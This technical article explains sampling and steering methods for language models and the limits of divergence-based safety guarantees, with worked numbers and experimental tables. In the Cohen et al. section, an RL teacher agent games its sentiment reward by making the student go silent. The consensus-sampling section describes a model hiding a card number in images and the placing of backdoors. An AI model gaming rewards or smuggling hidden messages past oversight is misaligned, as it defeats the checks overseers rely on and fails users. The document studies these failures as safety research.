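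The token-level score gave "a great guy." too much weight relative to "Carl Sagan." Words such as "a" and "my" are likely openings under either prompt, but many possible continuations then share that probability. As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under a joint prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is". The whole-string scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the joint-prompt scores. The token-level scores had a correlation of 0.090, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

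The contrast probably overstates the difference somewhat, because the search had already selected completions with high token-level scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to weaken a correlation. It also comes from a single pair of prompts. Still, the whole-string product clearly matched the intended meaning of "both" in this case.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo is a sampling technique that puts the discarded sums back. Chan and colleagues' version works as follows:

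1. Start several copies of the answer, known as particles, each with the same weight.
2. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the token-level product.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by the sum that the rescaling divided out at that step.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set from the old one in proportion to weight, then make the weights equal. Heavy particles multiply and light ones disappear.
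5. When all particles have finished, pick one in proportion to its weight.

In the worked example with ten particles, about seven begin with X and three with Y. At the second token, step 3 multiplies the weight of each X particle by 0.0198 and leaves the Y weights unchanged, so the Y particles hold 96% of the total weight. But in about one run in forty, all ten particles begin with X, and reweighting cannot recover the answer that begins with Y. The method reaches the exact product only as the number of particles grows without limit.

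Chan and colleagues tested it on three open-weight models, using ten particles to combine two prompts for the same model. The table gives percent accuracy for the better single prompt, then for the product.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 37.1 → 41.2 | 13.6 → 15.8 | 26.2 → 28.5 |
| Writing database queries | 36.9 → 41.9 | 54.5 → 56.2 | 36.4 → 35.7 |
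| Writing valid JSON | 86.1 → 88.9 | 95.9 → 95.5 | 87.8 → 87.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 73.6 → 78.1 | 84.8 → 77.2 | 15.4 → 33.1 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 58.3 → 54.5 | 73.3 → 72.8 | 77.2 → 75.3 |

The product beat the better prompt in eight of the fifteen cases, none of them multiple-choice. These figures reflect both the benefit of combining prompts and the benefit of sampling the combination properly. For Phi-4 on word sorting, the token-level product scored 26.2%, no better than the best prompt alone, and sequential Monte Carlo raised this to 28.5%, although the confidence intervals overlap slightly. In related runs that used the lower of the two prompts' probabilities instead of their product, changing how often step 4 happened, or removing it, moved accuracy by less than one point, so most of the method's effect came from the reweighting in step 3.

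On the JSON task, Llama took 0.33 seconds per answer on its own, 1.93 with the token-level product, 4.62 with ten particles and 19.54 with 75. Combining models that split text into tokens differently took much longer, 76 to 155 seconds, because the program then has to work byte by byte.

Experiments with a single model give clearer evidence for the correction. Lowering the temperature raises each token's probability to a power and rescales at every step, while "power sampling" raises the probability of the whole answer to that power and rescales once. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) proves, using two-token texts, that the two methods can favour different first tokens. Suppose first token A has a probability of 0.4 and only one possible continuation, while first token B has a probability of 0.6 and three equally likely continuations. With a power of 2, low-temperature sampling picks A 31%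 of the time, and power sampling picks it 57% of the time.

*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) compared low temperature with sequential Monte Carlo on Qwen2.5-7B, using a power of 4. On MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, ordinary sampling scored 49.8%, low temperature 62.8%, and sequential Monte Carlo 71.5%. Low temperature, which adjusts each token separately, therefore achieved over half of the gain, and the sequential Monte Carlo correction added the rest. Sequential Monte Carlo took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling. The extra time was modest because the particles run in parallel on the same processor. In the same comparison, the method from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), which samples possible continuations before choosing a token, scored 70.8% and took 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling.

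Sequential Monte Carlo needs fewer particles when step 2 better predicts the rest of the answer. Dang and colleagues trained a simpler statistical model to imitate the language model and estimate how likely each token was to lead to a valid ending. Using these estimates, sequential Monte Carlo came close to the target with far fewer particles. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) saves computation by having a 1-billion-parameter Llama model propose tokens for an 8-billion-parameter one. Its version of power sampling was 10% more accurate on the first attempt than the larger model alone.

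None of these experiments subtracted a reference. With subtraction, the sums in step 3 have no upper limit, so one particle could receive almost all the weight if it includes a token to which the reference wrongly assigns a probability near zero.

### The same gap in diffusion models

Guidance has the same defect in image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps. At each noise level, it estimates which small change would make the image more probable, and guidance exaggerates the label's effect on that estimate. Guidance is meant to produce the tilted distribution over finished images, but adjusting each step this way does not produce it.

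Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, proved that guidance in diffusion models does not sample from the tilted distribution. Adding noise averages a distribution over nearby points, while tilting raises its values to powers. The order matters because, for example, the average of 1² and 3² is 5, but the square of their average is 4. The correct denoising steps would come from tilting the distribution and then adding noise, but guidance does these in the opposite order. Token-level steering makes a similar swap. The probability an expert gives to an opening X is the sum of its probabilities for all answers that begin with X. The decoder multiplies these sums across experts, when it should multiply the experts' probabilities for each answer and then add the products.

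In Chidambaram and colleagues' simplest case, two classes of points do not overlap. Every point then belongs to its class with probability 1, so raising that probability to a power changes nothing, and the tilted distribution is the same at any guidance strength. Yet the guided samples crowd towards the edge of their class, away from the other one. The proof assumes a perfect model. If the model has any error, strong enough guidance can push samples outside the data's range.

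Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, found a similar pattern with two overlapping bell curves. Guided samples formed tighter groups that were farther apart than in the tilted distribution, and at a guidance weight of γ = 5 (a strength of 4), some landed where real data are rare. The loss of variety seems to have a limit. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, gave the image generator FLUX-Klein-9B prompts whose results split about evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. Stronger guidance increased the share of the version their theory predicted, but some of the other version remained.

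Masked diffusion language models link the two settings. They begin with every token hidden and reveal the text over several steps. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) proved that guidance samples exactly from the tilted distribution when the text has one token, but generally does not once it has two. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) reports the equivalent failure for rules about the output, where each step can be exact but the steps together produce the wrong texts too often. It also uses sequential Monte Carlo to correct this.

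### Steering only the last hidden state

Some methods could not reach the ideal tilted distribution even with unlimited sampling. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of activation steering that adds a vector to the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes the logits. This list is much shorter than the vocabulary, so changing it cannot produce most patterns of change in the logits. Suppose the hidden state were a single number, and raising it by one added 1, 2 and 3 points to the logits of three tokens. Raising it would favour the third token and lowering it would favour the first, but no change to it would favour the second over both of the others.

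The vectors in Entesari and colleagues' method also depend only on a token's position. The fifth token receives the same adjustment whatever the first four were, although the right adjustment usually depends on them. The researchers conclude that the ideal distribution generally lies outside the family of distributions these vectors can produce, so the best available choice is the member with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal. Steering was still useful, as their method for finding that member earned the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, on models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters.

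The limit on logit patterns also affects distribution steering when the reference is the same model with a different prompt, as in context-aware decoding. Both sets of logits come from the same final calculation, so a change in the last hidden state could have produced the difference between them. Here, though, the change can vary with the preceding text. Using a separate reference model avoids the limit.

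### Consequences for honesty

Honesty is a property of whole statements, and a single token is usually only part of one. If a model is asked for the capital of Washington State, "Seattle" can begin a false answer or a true one, such as "Seattle is the largest city, but the capital is Olympia". Lowering the probability of "Seattle" at the first token makes both answers less likely.

In the worked example, let X be "The capital is", let Y be "I'm not sure", and let c and d be two cities. The token-level product starts a definite claim 69% of the time and then picks a city at random, although each expert alone would almost always pick one particular city. The whole-answer product gives "I'm not sure" 96% of the time. That is a sensible response to disagreement, but it may not be honest, because if the first expert is the model being steered, that model strongly favors c over d.

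Even steering whole answers may not be enough, because one statement can have many wordings. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) reports a related problem with power sampling, which raises the probability of each line of reasoning to a power. Suppose three lines of reasoning lead to the right answer with a probability of 0.2 each, one leads to a wrong answer with 0.3, and the rest is scattered. The right answer is twice as likely as the wrong one, but raising each line's probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives the wrong answer 63%. When Yang and colleagues applied the fourth power before taking a majority vote among sampled answers, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 points. Likewise, an honest statement with many possible phrasings could become less likely than a false one with a single stock phrasing, even if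 the sampler reproduced the whole-answer formula exactly.

Chan et al. and Azizi et al. measured correctness on tasks such as mathematics and code, so they did not test whether sequential Monte Carlo makes steered models more honest. Multiple-choice tests that read only the probability of a single answer letter can't show whether it does, because token-level and whole-answer steering give the same result when the answer is one token.

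## What can be proved about staying close to a trusted model

A decoder can limit how far it moves from a trusted reference model at each token. Several theorems show that, for every prompt, such limits also bound the probability of a bad text in terms of its probability under the reference. Some of these bounds are strong and others permit almost anything, often because they measure distance in different ways.

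### A divergence budget for each token

Anchored Decoding, which He and colleagues built to stop models from reciting copyrighted books, meets a standard called near access-freeness that Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed in 2023. The standard compares a model with a safe model, which is one trained without the protected works. A model meets the standard with budget K if, on every prompt, the KL divergence of its output distribution from the safe model's is at most K.

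The ideal output distribution would be as close as possible to the larger model while staying within K of the trusted one. Finding it would mean comparing all possible texts, so He and colleagues give each token its own budget and solve a smaller problem. Let p be the larger model's distribution over the next token, r the trusted model's, and k the token's budget. The decoder looks for the q that

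minimises KL(q‖p) subject to KL(q‖r) ≤ k.

The solution is a weighted geometric mean,

q(x) = p(x)^β × r(x)^(1−β) / Z,

with β between 0 and 1, so the decoder interpolates between the two models and never extrapolates. The program finds β by a numerical search for the largest value that fits the budget. With a budget of zero, β is 0 and the trusted model alone chooses the token. If p is already within k nats of r, β is 1 and the larger model chooses it unaided.

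In the Seattle example, the first model favours Seattle and the trusted model favours Olympia, and their distributions are 0.92 nats apart, measured from the first model to the trusted one. The halfway mixture puts Olympia at 55% and is only 0.19 nats from the trusted model, so a budget of 0.19 nats produces that mixture. Any budget above 0.92 nats leaves Seattle as the most likely answer, at 67%.

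The chain rule of KL divergence extends these limits to the whole text. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio between two models' probabilities for a text is a sum with one term per token. Averaging over texts drawn from q gives

KL(whole text) = average of (KL at token 1 + KL at token 2 + …).

If no token exceeds its budget, the whole text can't exceed the sum of the budgets. At 1.5 nats per token, a 200-token text stays within 300 nats. The rescaling that distorts token-level steering doesn't weaken this bound, because the bound applies to whatever distribution the decoder produces. But He and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not be as close to the larger model as a total of 300 nats would permit.

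A fixed limit on each token would leave some of the total allowance unused, since the two models nearly agree on many tokens and differ sharply on a few. The decoder therefore carries any unused allowance forward. With an allowance of 1 nat per token, if the first three tokens use 0.2 nats each, the fourth may use up to 4 − 0.6 = 3.4 nats. The total used never exceeds the per-token allowance times the number of tokens so far, so the bound on the whole text still holds.

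The decoder also starts with a negative budget if the prompt looks like memorised text. It computes the log-ratio of each prompt token's probability under the larger model to its probability under the trusted one, then subtracts the average of the five highest from the budget. If the prompt is the opening of a famous novel, the first few tokens may have to come from the trusted model alone.

### How much copying it prevents

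He and colleagues prompted the models with passages from 16 copyrighted novels and compared the continuations with the real text on six measures of overlap. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the larger model and the trusted model it closed. To check how much the protection reduced quality, they also had the models write biographies and counted the share of claims that a web search supported. They had a language model grade the fluency of the novel continuations from 1 to 5. The table gives some results for Llama 3.1 70B, anchored to their 1.8-billion-parameter model.

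| Budget per token | Total for 200 tokens | Longest copied run (words) | Supported claims | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | 0 nats | 1.7 | 9% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 nats | 100 nats | 1.7 | 24% | 3.5 |
| 1.5 nats | 300 nats | 1.7 | 48% | 3.9 |
| 5 nats | 1,000 nats | 3.5 | 53% | 4.0 |
| 10 nats | 2,000 nats | 5.8 | 54% | 4.0 |
| 15 nats | 3,000 nats | 9.9 | 54% | 4.0 |
| Llama alone | no limit | 10.7 | 52% | 4.0 |

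He and colleagues' main result is that the method closes up to 75% of the gap while keeping nearly all of the larger model's fluency and factual accuracy. The result for this pair is slightly better. At 5 nats per token, about 80% of the gap closes by the six measures, with no visible loss of fluency or accuracy. At 1.5 nats, over 99% of the gap closes, but the share of claims with support falls by about four percentage points. The best competing method at the 75% level replaces the large model's probabilities for common words with a small model's, and only 44% of its claims had support.

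Generation took only 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone because the second model is small. The byte-level variant took 1.5 times as long. It also took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte, compared with 0.14 seconds for Llama, mostly because of the debt calculation.

### One in a million

Suppose the trusted model produces a certain bad output once in a million answers. If a steered model stays within a limit of 2 nats, how likely that output can become depends on what the limit applies to.

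Suppose the trusted model gives a bad output a probability of one in a million. One option is to limit the worst-case ratio, so that no output becomes more than e² (about 7.4) times as likely as it was under the trusted model. The bad output then has a probability of at most about 7 in a million. Another option is to limit the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio over the steered model's outputs, to 2 nats. The steered model can then give the bad output in about 18% of answers, an increase by a factor of 180,000. The log-ratio for that output is about 12.1 nats, but weighted by 18%, it contributes only about 2.2 nats. The other outputs become slightly less likely, which brings the total down to about 2.

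| Limit on the whole answer | Most the worst-case limit allows | Most the KL limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.1 in a million | 1.2% |
| 2 nats | 7.4 in a million | 18% |
| 5 nats | 148 in a million | 41% |
| 13.8 nats | 100% | 100% |

At 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, neither limit rules out any probability for this event. An allowance of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats after 200 tokens and passes 13.8 after about 1,400. The smallest allowance that He and colleagues tried was 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats over their 200 tokens, so their theorem gives no protection against a one-in-a-million event at any setting they tested.

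A model that has never seen a long passage is much less likely to reproduce it than one that has. If the trusted model gives each token of a 200-token passage a probability of about 5%, reproducing the passage with certainty requires a total divergence of 600 nats from that model. A total of 1,000 nats is therefore more than enough, and 300 nats is enough to reproduce the passage about half the time. Yet measured copying fell by 80% at 1,000 nats, so the size of the total can't explain the drop.

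The timing of the budget probably explains why the method reduces copying in experiments. He et al. found that copying usually begins in the first few tokens, when the decoder has little unused budget saved up and may still be in debt. In one example, the memorised continuation of a novel soon reaches the names of Dutch churches, to which the small model would assign very low probability. The decoder reproduced them with a budget of 15 nats per token but not with 10. Once the text departs from the book's wording, the larger model is less likely to recite the rest. If this explanation is right, the experiments support the method better than the theorem does, and the protection may not extend to faults that appear late in an answer, when the decoder has saved up a large budget.

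A worst-case version of Anchored Decoding caps each token's probability at e^k times the trusted model's, and the exponents add up along the text in the same way. In He and colleagues' tests, it gave a better trade-off than the KL version for fluency and a worse one for factual accuracy. They prefer the KL version for copyright because courts look at the overall similarity of two works. The worst-case version is the relevant one for a rare but dangerous statement.

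Repeated queries weaken both guarantees. Over 100,000 independent answers, the trusted model has about a 10% chance of producing the bad output at least once. Under a worst-case limit of 2 nats per answer, that chance can be as high as 52%. Under a KL limit of the same size, it can reach 86% within ten answers.

Near access-freeness has the same weakness, because it sets a limit for each prompt separately. Suppose someone asks for word number n of a novel, and the trusted model, which has never seen the novel, gives each of 60,000 words the same probability. A model that always answers correctly is only 11 nats away. A limit of 11 nats per answer would let a model recite the entire novel, one word per question. He and colleagues themselves warn that meeting the standard does not certify that an output infringes no copyright.

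### Agreement among several models

The theorems so far need one model that everyone agrees to trust. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, need only a group of models of which some number, s, are safe, and nobody has to know which ones. Their main worry is harm that no inspection of the output could reveal, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary image or a disguised flaw in a long program. The algorithm works on whole answers:

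1. Pick one of the models at random and let it write an answer.
2. Compute the probability of that answer under every model.
3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all of them.
4. If the answer fails, start again. After R failed rounds, return nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the models assign an answer probabilities of 4, 5 and 6 in a billion, the algorithm accepts it with probability 4.5/5, or 90%. If one model is hiding a message in its answer, it may give that answer a probability of 998 in a billion while the other two give it 1 in a billion each. The algorithm then accepts it with probability 0.3%.

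The safety proof starts with a single round, in which an answer is sampled with its average probability across all the models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability gives the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to that answer. This can't exceed the average over any particular s models, including the s models that produce bad outputs least often. Summing over all bad outputs shows that the chance of a round returning one is at most the average risk of those s models. Over R rounds, the chance is at most R times that average.

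The result is a worst-case guarantee that holds for any set of bad outputs, so nobody has to define "bad" in advance. If each of the s safe models produces a bad output once in a million answers and R is 7, the algorithm does so at most 7 times in a million, about the same as under the worst-case limit of 2 nats. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message, which is 3 bits for R = 7, though the total can grow over repeated questions. They show that any rule with a lower worst-case risk must abstain more often.

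However, the algorithm sometimes returns nothing. How often this happens depends on the overlap between the safe models. To calculate the overlap, take the lowest probability that any safe model gives each answer, and add these up over all answers. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of returning nothing after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. This bound is 48% for 7 rounds. Lowering it to 1% takes 44 rounds, which raises the limit on risk to 44 in a million.

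For long texts, the overlap may be far smaller than 0.2. Two models that overlap by 90% at each token might overlap by less than one in a billion over 200 tokens. Even minor differences, such as a preference for certain punctuation, can accumulate and reduce the overlap, although a good model tends to continue whatever convention the text has already adopted. Models overlap much more on short answers such as yes or no. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having large models supply brief hints to a small model that writes the answer, but they leave this mostly to future work.

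The test of consensus sampling on real model outputs was small and favourable. It used Janus-Pro-7B, an open-weight image generator, as two ordinary sources and added a third that hid a 20-digit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would give an image with the hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one over 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts at R = 1 and on none at R = 4. With 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely.

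*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that always answers. If all R rounds fail, it picks one of the rejected candidates by a second rule. Its bound on risk therefore has an extra term, the chance that all the rounds fail multiplied by the risk of the second rule. The paper treats this term as negligible for large R, but that holds only if the models overlap well. If each round has a one-in-a-million chance of success and R is 20, the second rule chooses nearly every answer, and the theorem doesn't limit how risky those answers are.

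Consensus also gives no protection against faults that the models share. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, because an attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than k − s of the k models, while some jailbreaks work on many models at once. Similarly, if all the models learned a popular misconception from similar training text, they will all give it a high probability, and the algorithm will accept it.

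### Good answers that the base model rarely gives

A limit on divergence doesn't distinguish good outputs from bad ones. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to near certainty takes 13.8 nats, whether the answer is a dangerous lie or an obscure truth. The effect appeared when He and colleagues grouped their biographies by how well known each person was. As they loosened the limit, accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones. It also levelled off lower for obscure people, because the larger model was also less accurate about them.

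*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit that more computation can't overcome. In its setting, a base model proposes answers and an imperfect reward model scores them. The simplest method, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The limit applies to best-of-N and to any other method that uses the same information.

The limit depends on coverage, which describes how readily the base model gives the answers one wants. Take an ideal way of responding and average the ratio

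(ideal probability of an answer) / (base model's probability of it)

over the answers that the ideal would give. Call the result C. If the ideal is always to give one particular answer, and the base model gives that answer 1% of the time, C is 100. A high C means poor coverage. Let ε be the typical error of the reward model (the root of its mean squared error) on answers drawn from the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method, and any C from 16 up to the largest possible for the base model, there is a task on which the method falls short of the ideal by at least

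¼ × √C × ε.

With scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25 when C is 100 and at least 0.5 when C is 400. The shortfall can be this large because ε is the reward model's error averaged over answers the base model usually gives. The reward model can be badly wrong about rare answers, which are the ones that matter when coverage is poor, without raising ε much.

Best-of-N makes this worse as N grows, because a larger sample contains more rare answers that the reward model overrates. In tests on school mathematics problems, its accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. Huang and colleagues designed an alternative that penalises making answers much more likely than they are under the base model. They proved that it achieves the best performance the limit allows, up to constant factors, and that it doesn't get worse as N increases.

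The theorem is a worst-case result, so a particular reward model may do better on a particular task. But it shows that to make a model more truthful, a steering method would need either a model that already gives the true answer fairly often or a signal for truth that is accurate even for answers the model almost never gives. In contrastive methods, that signal is the log-ratio between the two models.

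### When the trusted model is an imitation

Many proposals have no direct access to the distribution of the people or texts they trust, so they use a model trained to imitate them. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a capable agent close to an imitator can fail to restrain it. They consider agents that learn by trial and error to earn reward (reinforcement learning), with a KL penalty or budget that keeps them near an imitator of human behaviour.

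Suppose the trusted person never takes a certain action, the imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The KL divergence of the agent from the imitator is zero, and that of the person from the imitator is about 0.01 nats. But the divergence of the agent from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action the person never takes. Training an imitator reduces only the divergence of the person from the imitator, which doesn't limit how far the agent can diverge from the person.

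The main argument concerns an ideal imitator that reasons by Bayes' rule. It considers every computer program that could be generating the person's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight at the outset, and updates the weights as it observes. The argument has four premises:

1. In a new kind of situation, such an imitator must give some probability to actions the person would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out.
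2. An agent seeking reward can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them ("search for whatever earns the most reward").
4. An imitator that favours short programs is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

The proof adds a clause to each program that might describe the person: "once event E has happened, act to maximise reward". If E has never happened, the original and altered programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour either. The altered program is longer only by the length of the clause. If that length is 20 bits (an invented figure, and too small for a real clause), the altered programs have at least about a millionth of the originals' weight. When E happens, the agent can switch to maximising reward, which adds about 20 bits,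 or 13.9 nats, to its divergence from the trusted model. Continuing to maximise reward then adds almost nothing more, however long the agent runs.

More training data barely helps. It helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extraordinarily slowly. They also show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, instead of KL divergence would be worse. Under that limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted person and not an imitation.

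To test for the effect in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in conversations with a student. The open-weight model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and was also the agent's reference model. The reward was the positivity of the student's replies, as scored by a small sentiment model. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, and this earned more reward than real conversation did. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons. Longer conversations with the same total budget did not make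 the silence less frequent, so a small average divergence per token did not indicate normal behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues note that e^10 is about 22,000 and doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would respond to a student this way. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. The experiment supports the first two premises and the fourth. It does not test the third, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. There were also only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. No one could build the ideal imitator in the theorem, so how closely real networks resemble it is an open question.

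The theorem does not apply directly to a decoder such as Anchored Decoding, which doesn't search for reward. But the larger model may have learned to seek reward during training, and the decoder limits only how far its output can move from the trusted model's. It doesn't limit how far the output can move from what the people who wrote the trusted model's training data would write.

Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of the best-supported explanations of the person's behaviour and gives each action the smallest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator requests help from a person. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. An agent that stays within a KL budget of this imitator therefore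 stays within the same budget of the person, and it cannot do anything the person would never do.

The construction resembles consensus sampling, since both use the lowest probabilities in a group of models and sometimes decline to act. An earlier theorem by some of the same researchers shows that the requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody has a practical way to compute the imitator, so it has not been tested in experiments. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

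### Finding a reference that deserves trust

All these guarantees assume that the reference model is trustworthy. For copyright, there is at least a way to check this, because it depends on what the model was trained on. He and colleagues could list their small model's training data and confirm that it did not include the 16 novels, although a famous line might still have entered through someone's blog post.

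Honesty and factual accuracy have no comparable test. Text under an open licence can be false, and a model trained only on true statements could still combine them into false ones. He and colleagues report that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, their trusted model chose the true answer 26% of the time, while the larger model it was supposed to restrain did so 30% of the time. In the biographies, evidence supported only 9% of the trusted model's claims. A proof that an output stays close to this model is useful against copying, but it doesn't guarantee truth, because the trusted model is the less accurate of the two.

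A stronger trusted model would help, and He and colleagues found that using one with 7 billion parameters reduced the drawbacks of anchoring. But it is also harder to establish that a model is safe when it is capable enough to be right about most things. Consensus sampling relies on several models instead of one, but enough of them must still be safe. The pessimistic imitator requires the true explanation to be among those it considers. None of the proofs provides a way to check these assumptions.

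## Experiments on keeping answers faithful to supplied documents

It is easier to test whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document than whether a reference model is trustworthy, because researchers can check the answer against a fixed text. The reference in context-aware decoding is also easier to interpret than those in other forms of steering, because it is the same model run without the document.

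### The original method

For each possible next token, Shi and colleagues compute

(1 + α) × (logit with the document) − α × (logit without it)

and then apply softmax. This is the general guidance formula, with α as the guidance strength. If a document has no effect on the model's predictions, the two sets of logits match and the formula changes nothing at any strength.

Their main test is NQ-Swap, described earlier, in which the answers in altered documents count as correct. It creates knowledge conflicts, in which a document contradicts what the model learned in training. The original questions and Wikipedia passages come from Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of search queries. In another test, MemoTrap, the model must end a proverb with an unusual word, as in "Better late than early". The table shows the percentage of exact matches before and after steering at α = 1 for the largest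 model in each of four families.

| Model | NQ-Swap | NQ with original passages | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 14.7 → 29.0 | 29.4 → 35.5 | 28.4 → 41.0 |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 → 36.8 | 22.8 → 32.1 | 37.1 → 57.3 |
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 | 25.8 → 50.6 |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 → 77.1 | 85.5 → 82.5 | 82.0 → 88.7 |

At α = 0.5, steering also made news summaries more consistent with their source articles on all eight models tested. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are only of historical interest.

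FLAN-T5 was the only model family that steering made worse on the original passages. Shi and colleagues attributed this to its training, which had included NQ. Later results suggest a broader explanation, that steering helps little and can do harm when a model already uses its documents well, as FLAN-T5 did. Newer models also use documents better than older ones before any steering is applied. Without it, Llama 3 70B gives the substituted answer on about 56% of NQ-Swap questions, while LLaMA 30B did so on about 10%.

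### One question, two passages

*Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NQ-Swap. The question asks when Ireland gained its independence from England, and the altered passage begins "In 1971, after the Irish War of Independence". Given this passage, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, still answered 1922. With context-aware decoding it answered 1971, which the test counts as correct.

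The table shows the arithmetic with invented probabilities. Each year counts as one token, and a copy of the passage would begin with the word "In".

| Next token | No passage | Altered passage | Altered, steered at α = 1 | True passage | True, steered at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 97% | 50% | 2% | 80% | 25% |
| 1971 | 1% | 40% | 95% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| In | 2% | 10% | 3% | 19.9% | 75% |

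The altered passage makes 1971 forty times as likely, and steering amplifies that increase until 1971 is almost certain. The true passage gives 1922, which the model already assigned a probability of 97% from memory. The passage can hardly raise that probability, but it makes "In" ten times as likely. Steering therefore promotes "In", and the model starts to copy the sentence.

An answer that begins "In 1922, after the Irish War of Independence" is still true, but exact-match scoring marks it wrong because of the extra words. Other changes are real errors. Lee and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how many games in a row a basketball team had won. It correctly answered 111 from a passage about the team's "two longest winning streaks", but context-aware decoding changed the answer to "two".

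### The cost when document and memory agree

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) measured this harm in *AdaCAD* by building a counterpart to NQ-Swap. They asked Llama 3 70B to answer 500 questions without documents, then edited each passage to contain the model's own answer. Plain decoding gave that answer 88.2% of the time, and context-aware decoding at strength 1 gave it 64.0%. On passages that contradicted the model, context-aware decoding at the same strength had raised the score from 51.6% to 79.6%. It reordered the 20 most likely tokens by almost the same amount in both tests, so the difference between the model's distributions with and without the passage did not shrink enough when the passage agreed with the model.

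*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on questions that each model could already answer, supplying a passage that contained the correct answer. Steering at strength 1 cut exact-match accuracy from 64.8% to 21.3% on Llama 3 8B, from 86.0% to 36.3% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 82.8% to 25.0% on Mistral 7B. Llama typically gave the right name and then kept copying the passage. Qwen stopped too early, so that "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander". Mistral produced rows of underscores and fragments of web pages. Exact match overstates the damage to Llama's answers, but Qwen's and Mistral's would be of little use to a reader.

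### Adjusting the strength to the conflict

Wang and colleagues' method, AdaCAD, sets the strength separately for each token. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the Ireland example, the altered passage gives a strength of about 0.25, so 1971 has a probability of 64%. The true passage gives a strength of about 0.07, so 1922 remains the most likely answer at 77%.

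*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) combines several signals, including how much the document reduces the model's uncertainty and how far the model's top-ranked token leads the second-ranked one. The paper uses Wang and colleagues' evaluation programs. The table gives both papers' results for Llama 3 70B, with the five ordinary tests averaged. Four of these are question-answering sets, including NQ, and the fifth requires calculations from tables.

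| Method | NQ-Swap | Average of five ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 55.7 | 68.6 |
| Context-aware decoding, α = 1 | 81.3 | 50.7 |
| AdaCAD | 70.1 | 68.4 |
| CoCoA | 88.3 | 75.8 |

AdaCAD avoids nearly all the loss that a fixed strength causes on ordinary passages, but it doesn't improve on plain decoding there. Its advantage over plain decoding in the overall average comes from NQ-Swap, where its gain is about 40% smaller than the gain from a fixed strength.

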